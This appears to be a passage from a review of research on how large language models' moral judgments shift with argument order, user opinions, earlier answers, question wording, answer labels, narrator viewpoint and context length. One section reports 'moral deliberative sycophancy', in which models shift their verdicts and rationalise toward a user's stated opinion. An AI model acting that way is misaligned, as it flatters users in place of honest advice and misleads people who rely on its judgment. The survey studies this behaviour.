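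An unknown part of the 13 to 22% would therefore have appeared even if the researchers had run the same conversations twice. The small talk could have served as a rough control. If a remark about the weather flipped 8% of recommendations, for example, a 13% flip rate for argument order would suggest only a small order effect. Tennant and colleagues instead report that small talk moved the average by less than 0.03 on a scale two points wide, which does not show how many verdicts changed.

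The recency effect is good evidence that argument order shifts these models' advice in conversation, because noise would not make all four lean toward the later argument only when the arguments came in separate messages. The flip rates do not reliably show how many individual verdicts the order changes.

### The user's opinion and new facts

To test the effect of the user's opinion, the researchers replaced the model's first reply with "Well, what do you think you should do?" and had the user answer for or against the act. On average, GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models shifted 0.04 to 0.13 points toward the user's opinion, or 2 to 6.5% of the scale. In individual cases the shift reached 1.5 points, enough to turn firm advice against an act into firm advice for it.

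Tennant and colleagues call this *moral deliberative sycophancy*, meaning that a model adjusts its reasons, as well as its verdict, to suit the user. As evidence, they had a model flag replies that seemed to rationalise the user's view, for example by offering a way to act with a clear conscience. Such language was more common when the user had stated an opinion, especially in the reply straight after it. But it also appeared when the user had stated no opinion, so the measure doesn't capture only sycophancy.

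Steadiness was not always a merit in this experiment, because a relevant new fact, such as a deadline or a physical obstacle, should be able to change a model's advice. Such facts moved recommendations in the everyday dilemmas by up to 0.66 points. Claude, the model least affected by the user's opinion, was also the least responsive to new facts. In the dilemmas about AI agents, a new reason in favour of acting moved its recommendations by only 0.15 points on average.

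One of its conversations shows that the low figure may not reflect simple stubbornness. A user on holiday asked whether to expose a resort that exploits local people, then claimed that armed guards searched every departing guest. Claude replied that each round of the conversation had added a constraint that justified doing nothing, and advised the user to leave safely and report the resort from home. Claude treated the sequence of messages as evidence about the user, which a good judge may sometimes do on the reasons view. Tennant and colleagues note that the model may also have suspected a test.

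### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Models also respond to their own earlier answers. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated this influence by asking 22 openly available models a yes/no question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserting either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and then asking a different question about chess. The two versions of each conversation differed by a single token. He used six questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, and paired the questions about each subject in both orders, giving 3,600 pairs.

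His measure, the *coupling*, is the log-odds of "yes" to the second question after a first "yes", minus the log-odds after a first "no". A coupling of zero means that the first answer made no difference. A coupling of 1 could mean a 62% chance of "yes" after a first "yes" and a 38% chance after a first "no".

Armstrong traced the effect to a shift in the models' internal state, a long list of numbers that changes as the model processes each token. Inserting "Yes" instead of "No" shifts this list in a direction that is largely the same across topics. When he removed that shared direction, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, whereas most of it remained when he removed a random direction. When he also left the first token of the conversation unedited, the removal hardly reduced the ability of 18 of 19 instruction-tuned models to predict ordinary text, though it changed how two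 models answered questions asked on their own. This remedy requires editing the model's internal state, which almost no user of a commercial chatbot can do.

Some coupling between answers is reasonable. Someone who has called chess a sport should probably be less ready to call it mainly a hobby, and a model that ignored its own answers would contradict itself. But Armstrong's results do not look like a general tendency toward consistency, because the same step along the shared direction pushes some second answers toward "yes" and others toward "no". It pushed 0 to 21% of questions the opposite way in three base models, and 14 to 49% in the post-trained versions of those models. Neuman proposed a similar comparison for separating inherited biases from acquired ones, and here post-training seems to have changed how a model uses its earlier answers. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share pushed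 the opposite way was 96%, and changing the standing instructions at the top of the conversation was enough to reverse the effect. Armstrong's questions call for opinions and classifications, and only a few, such as whether most politicians are honest, come near a moral judgment.

### The QQ equality

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asks whether models' order effects have the same structure as people's. The main example is a 1997 Gallup poll. Of the respondents asked about Bill Clinton first, 50% called him honest and trustworthy, and 60% then said the same of Al Gore. Of those asked about Gore first, 68% called Gore honest and trustworthy, and 57% then said the same of Clinton. Gore's lead over Clinton was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

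Yet one quantity hardly moved. The share of people who gave different answers to the two questions was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The *QQ equality* states that this share is the same in both orders:

q = P(answers differ when A comes first) − P(answers differ when B comes first) = 0

"QQ" stands for "quantum question" because the equality follows from a model of judgment that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics. Other researchers found that it held closely across 72 sets of human data, mostly national surveys. The equality can hold even when order greatly changes each question's share of "yes" answers.

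Passing the test does not show that a judge works as the quantum model describes. Kang proves that a much simpler process satisfies the equality exactly. Suppose that a fraction *r* of people just repeat their first answer, and the rest answer the second question as if it had come alone. The share who give different answers is then

(1 − r) × [P(A)(1 − P(B)) + (1 − P(A))P(B)]

where P(A) and P(B) are the shares who say "yes" to each question when it comes first. The formula is the same in both orders. With *r* = 0.4, it puts Clinton at 57% and Gore at 61% in second place, almost exactly as in the poll. But it also implies that 30% of people would give different answers, not 22%, so this simple process fits the averages better than it fits the people.

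People's verdicts on the trolley cases probably violate the equality, because the share who judge the two cases differently seems to depend on order. In the study by Lanteri and colleagues, order changed approval of diverting the trolley (Switch) by 16 points and left approval of pushing (Push) almost unchanged. If everyone who approves of pushing also approves of diverting, the share with different verdicts is about 16 points higher when Switch comes first. The equality could hold only if at least 8% of the people who read Push first approved of pushing and condemned diverting, which seems unlikely. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated the cases alike 24% of the time in one order and 45% in the other, which also suggests that the equality fails. Order moved opinions of Clinton and Gore toward each other, whereas in the trolley cases it mostly changes the verdict on Switch.

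Kang tried the test on one small model with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from historical surveys, five were new, and three were copies with the names swapped, in case the model had memorised the originals. Like Armstrong, he put each possible first answer into the conversation and read the probability of the second answer. The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs.

He rightly gives this result little weight. In 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the model's probabilities were above 99% or below 1%, which is nothing like the spread of opinion in a population. With probabilities this extreme, changing the order tends either to have no effect or to turn a near-certain "no" into a near-certain "yes", and the equality may hold only because no answer changed. Asking the model to reply as a survey respondent did not help much. Swapping the A and B labels on the answers also changed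 whether the equality held for 4 of the 13 pairs that used letters.

Kang used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the same model in which Armstrong found that an earlier answer nearly always pushes the next one the opposite way and that new instructions can reverse the effect. The failures in Kang's study may therefore reflect this unusual model more than language models in general.

### Comparing models with people

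A flip rate counts every verdict that changes when the order changes, while a shift between groups measures only the net change. Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 dilemmas, reverses the order, and finds that 10 verdicts change from no to yes and 10 from yes to no. The flip rate is 20%, but the share of "yes" verdicts is the same. If the same thing happened to 100 people, a study that gave each order to a separate group would find no order effect.

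If a share *a* of verdicts change to yes and a share *b* change to no, the flip rate is *a* + *b* and the net shift is *a* − *b*. The net shift never exceeds the flip rate, and it can be zero even when the flip rate is high. Experiments on people usually measure only the net shift.

How sensitive people look to order, compared with models, depends on the measure. Going by Lanteri's figures, order determines the verdict on diverting the trolley for 16 to 28% of people. This overlaps with the 13 to 22% for models in the DeepMind study, so the two look about equally sensitive. People look much more sensitive when the changes are measured in odds. Their odds of approving fell from about 16 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1, a factor of more than four, while the models' odds changed by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Neither comparison is fair, because Lanteri's experiment reordered cases and the DeepMind study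 reordered arguments. Odds also magnify changes that start near 100%.

Human and model judgments are better compared using the same questions and the same analysis. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) did this with a probability problem. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and one of them has just performed surgery. Participants estimated the chance that this person was the doctor. Some estimated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery before answering, and others did so afterwards.

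Vitali and Banaji found that order affected the estimates of 294 people and of two models that each answered 420 times. To measure the effect, they paired every estimate from one order with every estimate from the other. They then took the share of pairs in which the higher estimate came from one order and subtracted the share in which it came from the other. The result was 0.74 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people.

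This result supports the exchange view less clearly than it seems to, because the statistic doesn't measure how far answers move. In one order, all 210 of Claude's estimates were 100%, and in the other the median was 95%. This shift of about five points produced a very large effect because Claude's answers were so uniform, whereas people's are more spread out.

There was also a reason for the order effect. The models nearly always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%. If that is right, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and the correct estimate is 100%. Claude always answered 100% when it had just written down the 0%, but often gave a lower estimate when it had not. Asking for the evidence first made its answers more coherent, so a proponent of the reasons view could fairly count this order effect in the model's favour.

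Models do less well in a survey about affordable housing. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 843 Americans who had said how strongly they would support a housing project two miles from their home and another an eighth of a mile away. Either project could come first. The researchers told the models to answer as people with particular political loyalties who rented or owned their homes. They wanted to know how much more support falls among owners than among renters when the project is closer.

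On a four-point scale, the extra fall among owners was 0.285 in the human data and 0.242 for Qwen 2.5 14B, the closest model. But the model's figure differed by 0.367 depending on which project came first, which is more than the effect itself. If 0.242 is the average of the two orders, the model's estimates must have been about 0.06 in one and 0.43 in the other. A researcher who used a single order would have found either almost no difference between owners and renters or one about 1.5 times as large as in the human data.

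Cai and colleagues also found that the typical variance of the model's answers was about a tenth of that among people in the same group. Forty answers from one model are therefore a poor substitute for answers from forty people, and a shift between two batches of model answers can't be interpreted in the same way as a shift between two groups of people. The questions were about policy, but they involve a similar conflict between a person's own interests and other people's needs.

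Neither of these two experiments gives a model Switch and Push in both orders, which would be the most direct comparison with the philosophers. Such an experiment would need repeated runs of each order, to measure how much the model's ratings vary when the order stays the same, and a condition in which the model reads both cases before rating either. Familiarity would be a harder problem. The trolley problem very probably appears many times in a language model's training data, along with papers reporting that people judge Switch more harshly after Push, so the model could reproduce the human pattern from those papers without being subject to the order effect itself. New stories with the same structure would reduce that risk, much as Kang's swapped names were meant to do.

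## How wording, viewpoint and answer format move model verdicts

Describing the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths changes what philosophers choose. Wording affects language models too, and some also respond to things that people seem to ignore, such as whether a question is phrased so that "yes" or "no" expresses a given view.

### The pull toward "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, put 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4 (released in March 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024) and Llama 3 (April 2024). The models sometimes gave advice and sometimes answered as if they were participants in the study. When a dilemma set self-interest against the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When it set a moral rule against the best overall outcome, the models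 usually endorsed doing nothing, and they showed a stronger preference for inaction (*omission bias*) than people did.

Calling this a bias takes a side in a moral dispute. Foot thought killing is worse than letting die, and anyone who agrees has a reason to prefer inaction in many of these cases. The models' stronger preference could therefore reflect a stricter moral view.

The second study, with 490 people, is harder to explain that way. It again found the stronger omission bias, and also that the models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rephrasing the question changed their decision even when the physical act stayed the same. GPT-4o (May 2024) was an exception, and the people did not show this tendency.

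Suppose a model tends to answer "no" regardless of how a question is worded. In Switch, answering "no" to "Do you divert the trolley?" means five people die, while answering "no" to "Do you leave the trolley on its course?" means one person dies. A researcher who asks only one of these questions could draw a confident but false conclusion about the model's moral judgment. If all her questions ask whether to act, she may also mistake a bias toward the word "no" for omission bias, because "no" always favours inaction.

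No moral theory recommends saying "no" to both questions. The second study found this distortion in models but not in people who faced the same kind of dilemma, which is good evidence for the exchange view. But all the models date from 2023 and 2024.

### Word, position and verdict

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang tested newer models on 20 dilemmas taken almost word for word from the same materials. The dilemmas concern sacrificing some people for others, failing to act, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each, one option does more good overall but harms somebody or breaks a rule, and the other keeps to the rule. Huang ran 1.35 million trials between late June and late August 2026, each in a fresh session, on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the oldest from September 2025. Varying the reasoning settings gave 23 configurations. Some models refused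 to judge two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

When a model answers "yes", it gives an affirmative verdict, uses the word "yes", and picks the option that the question printed in a certain place. Any of the three could be what attracts it. Huang separates them by comparing pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE" the same course. If p₊ is the probability that the model endorses the course when endorsing it takes a "yes", and p₋ is the probability when it takes a "no", then

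stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Suppose the model endorses the course with probability 0.9 on the "approve" question and 0.4 on the "oppose" question. Its stance is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3, and its bias is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. It says "yes, I approve" 90% of the time and "yes, I oppose" 60% of the time, so it is biased toward answering "yes". The stance is its average endorsement rate, 65%, rescaled so that −1 means it always rejects the course and +1 means it always endorses it. A model with the same stance and no bias would endorse the course 65% of the time on both questions.

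Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), with reasoning switched off, had the largest bias, −0.91, when the question printed "yes" before "no". This means it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed. When "no" came first, the bias was −0.49. The average of the two figures, −0.70, is the bias toward the word "no", and half of the difference between them, −0.21, is the bias toward whichever word came last. These figures deserve some caution because Sonnet 4.5 often gave answers that Huang's software could not read, and only 43% of the planned sets of matching questions were complete.

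A model's lean toward "yes" could come from the word itself or from a tendency to affirm things. To tell these apart, Huang asked models to reply with "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse, and varied the verb and the printed order as before. A model that still leans toward whichever letter means "yes" favors the affirmative verdict itself, not just the word. The table shows results for four models with reasoning switched off, where negative numbers indicate a lean toward "no".

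| Model | Released | Bias in a yes/no question | Pull toward the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | −0.08 | +0.42 |

The two older models favored a particular word and a particular answer position, but showed no reliable preference for affirming or rejecting. The two newer ones seem almost unbiased on yes/no questions but lean toward the affirmative verdict when the answer options are letters instead of words. An auditor who asked each question only in its "approve" and "oppose" forms would rank Sonnet 4.5 worst and Luna among the best.

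Luna's results are hard to reconcile, however. A model with a pull toward affirming should also answer "yes" too often to ordinary yes/no questions, and Luna didn't. Either an opposite pull cancelled it there, or it appears only when the model has to convert its verdict into a letter. A further test in Huang's supplement suggests that the pull depends on the form of the question. When Huang reworded the whole question instead of changing one verb, Luna's pull shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The pull recurred when Huang replaced the letters with numerals and other labels, so it isn't a chance result, but +0.42 isn't a general measure of how agreeable Luna is.

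Huang reports at least one bias in all 23 configurations, and in 20 of them under a stricter test that corrects for the number of comparisons. Cheung and colleagues found that models tend to say "no". Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still do, but the tendency no longer holds for models in general. Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes", and GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) leaned neither way without reasoning but moved toward "yes" with it. But newer models are not always less biased. Claude Opus 5 (2026) still leaned toward "no" with reasoning off.

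### Ratings and free text

If the words and letters of the reply cause these biases, asking for ratings instead might avoid them. Huang had the model rate how acceptable a course of action was, in 24 versions that varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), its direction, the wording ("acceptable", "right" or "should"), and whether the question concerned the course of action or its alternative. The rated stance is the rating of the course of action minus that of the alternative, again from −1 to +1. It had a typical spread of 0.14 across the 24 versions, far below the 0.91 that the yes/no bias reached. Random variation between repeats accounted for only about a tenth of the variance in a typical configuration, so the spread was not just noise.

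Ratings have their own biases, but these are less likely to add up because no single word or letter is common to all 24 versions. But a consistent rating is not necessarily sound. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) gave the sacrificial course a stance of +0.99, while the panel averaged about −0.67. Gemini favored that course in every version and also chose it in free text, so this is a real disagreement between models that changing the format will not resolve.

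Huang also asked models to say in their own words what they would do, with no options or labels to choose from. Another model then recorded which course of action each reply chose, if any. Two judge models from different families agreed on 99.3% of about 23,000 replies, and all their disagreements were about whether a reply had committed to a course of action. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of the replies.

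The free-text stances matched the rated stances well, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas, and matched the averaged yes/no answers equally well. But a correlation shows only that the methods ranked the dilemmas similarly. It could stay just as high if free text made a model slightly more willing to sacrifice people in every dilemma. Similarly, the agreement between the judges shows that the replies were clear, but writing freely may not have removed every influence on them.

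### Why some models only look steady

Like position bias, these biases matter most in close cases, so a set of clear cases can make any model look steady. Huang handles this by fitting a curve to each model:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, m is how far the form of the question pushes the model, in the same units as θ, and s is how gradually the verdict changes as the stance moves from one side to the other. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. On a dilemma where the model's stance is neutral (θ = 0), it endorses the course 73% of the time in one form and 27% in the other, a bias of 0.46. On a dilemma where its stance is 0.8, the same push gives 99% and 95%, a bias of only 0.04.

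GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and its verdicts hardly changed with the form of the question, so it seems robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had small measured biases in yes/no questions, but it was near a tie on only three dilemmas. The fitted curve suggests a considerable pull toward "no", hidden by its mostly one-sided verdicts, and a weaker pull toward the option printed first. With so few near ties, the fit indicates the direction of these pulls better than their size.

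### What reasoning repaired

The largest biases shrank when models reasoned before answering. Reasoning cut the yes/no bias by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. At its highest setting, Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind.

But the improvement was uneven. In Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), maximum reasoning nearly removed the bias toward the last printed option, but the bias toward "no" remained. In Luna, the preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22, while the bias in ordinary yes/no questions did not change. In GPT-5.4 mini, bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 with a little reasoning, then fell to +0.11 with more.

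Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%. The setting can still affect whether a model answers. With reasoning off or low, Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly all of the 480 requests to rate the vet dilemmas. With a fixed reasoning allowance, it refused none, though it typically used only seven tokens of the allowance.

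Greene's theory links slow thought to approval of sacrificing one person for several, so one might also expect reasoning to make models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm for a better overall outcome. As a rough check, Huang's average ratings give some support for this in the GPT models but none in the Claude models. Between no reasoning and high reasoning, the average stance rose from 0.13 to 0.32 for GPT-5.4 mini, from 0.04 to 0.14 for GPT-5.5, and from −0.11 to 0.08 for Luna, the third GPT model. The averages for four Claude models changed by 0.04 or less between reasoning off and their largest reasoning setting. Huang lists these averages as background and does not test the differences.

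### Labels

The labels on the options can matter as much as the words "yes" and "no". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an earlier study in which Takemoto gave language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. In these dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the judge chooses which group of people or animals to spare. Takemoto reported that most models shared human priorities, such as saving more lives and saving humans before pets.

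Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's software had not distributed the options evenly. "Case 1" was the option that spared more people in three quarters of the dilemmas about numbers, and the option that spared the pets in three quarters of the dilemmas that set pets against humans. A model that always answered "Case 1", regardless of the options' content, would therefore appear to favor saving more lives and to prefer pets to people. The Llama 2 model they examined mostly picked "Case 1" in one format. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent values reversed.

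They then balanced the options and repeated the test with several models. The table shows the share of answers that changed when they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and the share that changed when they only put a pair of vertical bars between the parts of the prompt.

| Model | Released | New labels | New separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 53% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 38% | 12% |
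| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 36% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 20% | 11% |

Some of these changes are noise, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. The separator column gives a rough upper limit on that noise, since changing the punctuation should change answers at least as often as repeating the same prompt. By that estimate, the new labels changed at least 9% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers and at least 28% of Llama 2 7B's beyond what noise would explain.

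All of these models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. In Huang's data, arbitrary labels such as "1" and "2" pulled recent models much less than "yes" and "no" did. Huang's labels were balanced from the start, though, and balance matters whatever the model's age, because with unbalanced options even a small pull toward one label looks like a moral preference.

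### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested a closely related change by adding the word "not" to a proposal. For instance, one version proposes that a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment, the other proposes that it should not, and the model agrees or disagrees. They put 14 dilemmas to 16 models, mostly from 2025, and collected 30 answers to each version. They counted disagreeing with "should not" as endorsing the act.

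Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, endorsed the act 24% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not", so they disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals under either wording. This looks like the pull toward "no" again, expressed here as "disagree". Commercial models were mostly steadier, but two chosen at random agreed with each other less often when the proposal contained a "not" (59%) than when it didn't (73%).

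Disagreeing with "They should not do it" does not always mean endorsing the act, because one can consider it permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun read a sample of 198 answers themselves and found only one that took this position. But they also found that counting every answer as "agree" or "disagree" overstated real endorsement by 38%, because it forced hesitant answers and refusals into one of the two categories. In 13% of the sample, the reasoning contradicted the model's stated decision.

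They also report that a model judge could not replace the human readers, because it read hesitation as a definite view. Huang's judges almost always agreed, but they had less hesitation to misread, since the replies were written to state a decision and the judges had a category for replies that chose neither course.

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, reports more alarming results. Its index compares how often a model endorses an act across four versions of a question, and subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. The average was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. There are two reasons to discount this figure. First, two of the versions have the form "They should reach the goal even if it means taking the action", which adds the goal and a condition as well as a negation. The audit treats all four versions as logically equivalent, but *Framing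 Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* states that they are not. Second, noise raises the index, because it uses only the highest and lowest rates. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would score about 0.19 with 30 answers per version.

A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is insensitive to wording. Gemini 3 Flash scored zero in at least six of the audit's seven subject areas, but Huang's fit suggests this may be because the model favors one answer so strongly that few dilemmas are close enough to a tie for the wording to matter.

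### Who tells the story

The quarrels that people describe to chatbots are messier than trolley cases and hospital policies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite their Reddit dilemmas in eleven ways. Four other models judged the dilemmas: Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024), DeepSeek V3 (December 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that the story lacked information.

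Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, little more than noise would. Two rewritings that the researchers call changes of viewpoint flipped 24.3%, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts held through the trivial edits but not through the changes of viewpoint. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories covering every type of edit and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

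Rewriting Reddit posts in the third person, about "the main person", flipped 27.3% of model verdicts. A second rewriting kept the first person and only removed the forum's jargon and replaced its usual question with "Am I at fault?", but it still flipped 21.3%. Since the original posts were already in the first person, most of the effect seems to come from removing the forum's wording rather than from the change in viewpoint, which adds only about six percentage points. Reddit readers side with the narrator more often than not, and a model that recognises the forum's style may lean toward its usual verdict. After both rewritings, the models blamed one person less often and everyone or no one more often.

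On the reasons view, a few of these flips could be sensible. A narrator who defends himself gives a one-sided account, and a careful listener allows for that. A neutral third-person account has no such sign of bias. But this argument hardly justifies the flips in the version that stayed in the first person, because the narrator and his interests had not changed.

### Small social nudges

Six of the eleven rewritings added a sentence meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". They flipped 10.8% of verdicts, only about three points more than the trivial edits, but unlike those edits they moved verdicts in a consistent direction. Reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points, the largest effect of the six.

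Verdicts against the narrator rose by 1.9 points when he said that he had done nothing wrong. In one story, a man worried about his girlfriend's anxiety upsets her by trying to talk her out of a cup of Earl Grey. Three of the four models blamed nobody when he closed by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. After the rewriting replaced that question with the claim "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him paternalistic.

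His actions toward his girlfriend had not changed, so the verdict on them should not have changed either. One could argue that his certainty is evidence of a domineering attitude that the first version left open. The other nudges may also be evidence, because the opinions of friends who know both people are worth something. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their design cannot separate good evidence from mere rhetoric. It does show that models can respond to a user in ways other than flattery. In the DeepMind study of advice, most models moved toward the user's stated opinion, while here they became more suspicious of a user who insisted on his innocence.

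### Verdict first, explanation first, or no verdict at all

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also left the stories alone and changed how they asked for the verdict. They usually asked for the verdict first and then an explanation. In one alternative they asked for the explanation first, and in another they moved the same instructions to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. Overall, any two of these three arrangements gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. On unedited stories, asking for the explanation first flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions flipped 22.5%. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude's.

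The researchers conclude that how the question is asked matters more than any edit to the stories, but their samples don't support a direct comparison. They edited all 2,939 stories, and 55.6% of the original verdicts in that set blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict. For the prompt test, they chose 1,200 stories and rewritings, split evenly among four verdicts. This sample has far more cases in which everyone or no one is to blame, and those verdicts are the easiest to flip. The 22.8% and 7.5% flip rates therefore come from different mixtures of cases, and part of the gap would remain even if the prompts mattered no more than the edits. Still, in the models whose verdicts vary least between identical runs, the flips are too frequent to be noise. GPT-4.1 gave a different verdict in at least one of three identical runs for only 3.9% of the stories.

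Four reasoning models from early 2025 (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) were slightly more consistent on the same sample, with 19.4% of verdicts flipping. In the three models whose reasoning was visible, verdicts agreed across the prompts 37.9% of the time when the model stopped to recheck its view under every prompt, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. This is probably because models recheck more on hard cases, not because rechecking makes verdicts unstable. The models in this study are all at least a year and a half old, and nobody has repeated it on the current generation. Huang's data suggest that the size of such effects will differ from one new model to the next, and that some will be small.

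A last variation gave the models only the story, with no request for a verdict. Another model sorted the replies into the usual categories, and 55% of verdicts differed from those under the normal prompt. The models blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases instead of 38.2%, and in 21% they blamed nobody and offered no verdict. Most replies were sympathetic and practical. Such replies are hard to sort. Two people who tried it agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, although they agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator. Some of the 55% is therefore disagreement about how to read the replies.

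Free text worked much better in Huang's study, probably because Huang described two courses of action and told the model to choose one, while the Reddit prompt asked only what the narrator had asked. If a model is told to take a stance, free text can reveal that stance without the model being biased toward a particular answer word or letter. Most people who bring a quarrel to a chatbot don't demand a verdict, so the advice they get may be much gentler than the judgment the same model would give if it had to pick from a list of answers.

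## What long documents and long conversations do to model judgment

During a session, a language model's parameters stay fixed and only the text in its context window changes. Anything like fatigue in a model would therefore be a decline in judgment as that text gets longer. This can happen because a user supplies a long document or because a conversation continues for many messages. Researchers have found that performance drops in both cases, and the causes seem to differ.

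### How attention divides among tokens

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which use a step called *attention* to settle how much each earlier token influences the next one. Suppose a model has read a research application and is about to write whether the volunteers gave proper consent. From its current position it computes a list of numbers called the *query*, and for every earlier token it computes another list called the *key*. Comparing the query with a key gives that token a score, which is high if the token looks relevant. The model then turns the scores into weights:

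weight of token *i* = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the score of token *i*. The bottom of the fraction adds up the top for every token, so the weights always sum to one. The model uses them to take a weighted average of the information that the tokens carry, and passes the result on to the next step of the computation.

Because the weights sum to one, when one token's weight rises, the total weight on the others falls. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 and all the others score 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981 and e⁰ is 1, the relevant token's weight among 1,000 tokens is 2,981/(2,981 + 999), or about 0.75. Among 100,000 tokens it is 2,981/(2,981 + 99,999), or about 0.03, and the other 97% is spread thinly across the irrelevant tokens.

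A model that worked like this would be useless on long files, but a modest increase in the relevant token's score fixes the problem. Raising the score from 8 to 12.6 brings the weight back to 0.75 among 100,000 tokens, because a text a hundred times as long needs only 4.6 more points (the natural logarithm of 100). Training can teach a model to give relevant tokens higher scores or to push the scores of irrelevant tokens below zero. If the irrelevant tokens scored −5, the relevant one would keep a weight of 0.82 at the longer length with its score still at 8. A transformer also runs many attention computations, called *heads*, in parallel in each of its many layers. One head can pick out mentions of consent while another links "they" to the people it refers to, and later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

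Experiments suggest that models can learn to find information throughout a long text. *EntropyLong* (2025) reports that a model trained on texts chosen for their long-range connections always found a planted fact, at every position and every length up to 128,000 tokens. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) compared small models of several designs at the same length. The transformer with full attention was far better than the rest at finding planted text, which the paper attributes to "nearly lossless recall".

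Similar text is a harder problem than irrelevant text. If ten of the 1,000 tokens in the toy example score 7 because they look almost as relevant as the right one, the right token's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.20. Doubling every score would raise that weight to 0.99 among 100,000 unrelated tokens, but only to 0.42 if the ten similar tokens were also present. A file of thirty research applications contains many similar tokens, since every application has its own consent form.

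### Finding facts in long texts

The best-known experiment on long inputs is now mainly of historical interest. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and a search program had picked the others because they were similar to the question. Models did best when the right passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20%, and in the worst positions it dropped below 56.1%, its score with no passages at all. With only the right passage, it scored 88.3%.

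Thirty passages of no more than 100 tokens each fill only a few pages, so the problem appeared well below the length limit. Versions of the same models with longer context windows did no better on the same inputs. Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could return the random code paired with another random code. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, while several other models again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the input.

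A year later, *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found a different pattern, in which models generally favoured the most recent text and struggled with the middle and earlier parts. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributed the weakness in the middle to training that had never taught models that any position in a long text might matter. Training a small open model on questions whose answers lay in short segments scattered through long texts removed much of the weakness. It therefore seems to have come largely from training, and a current model may not have it.

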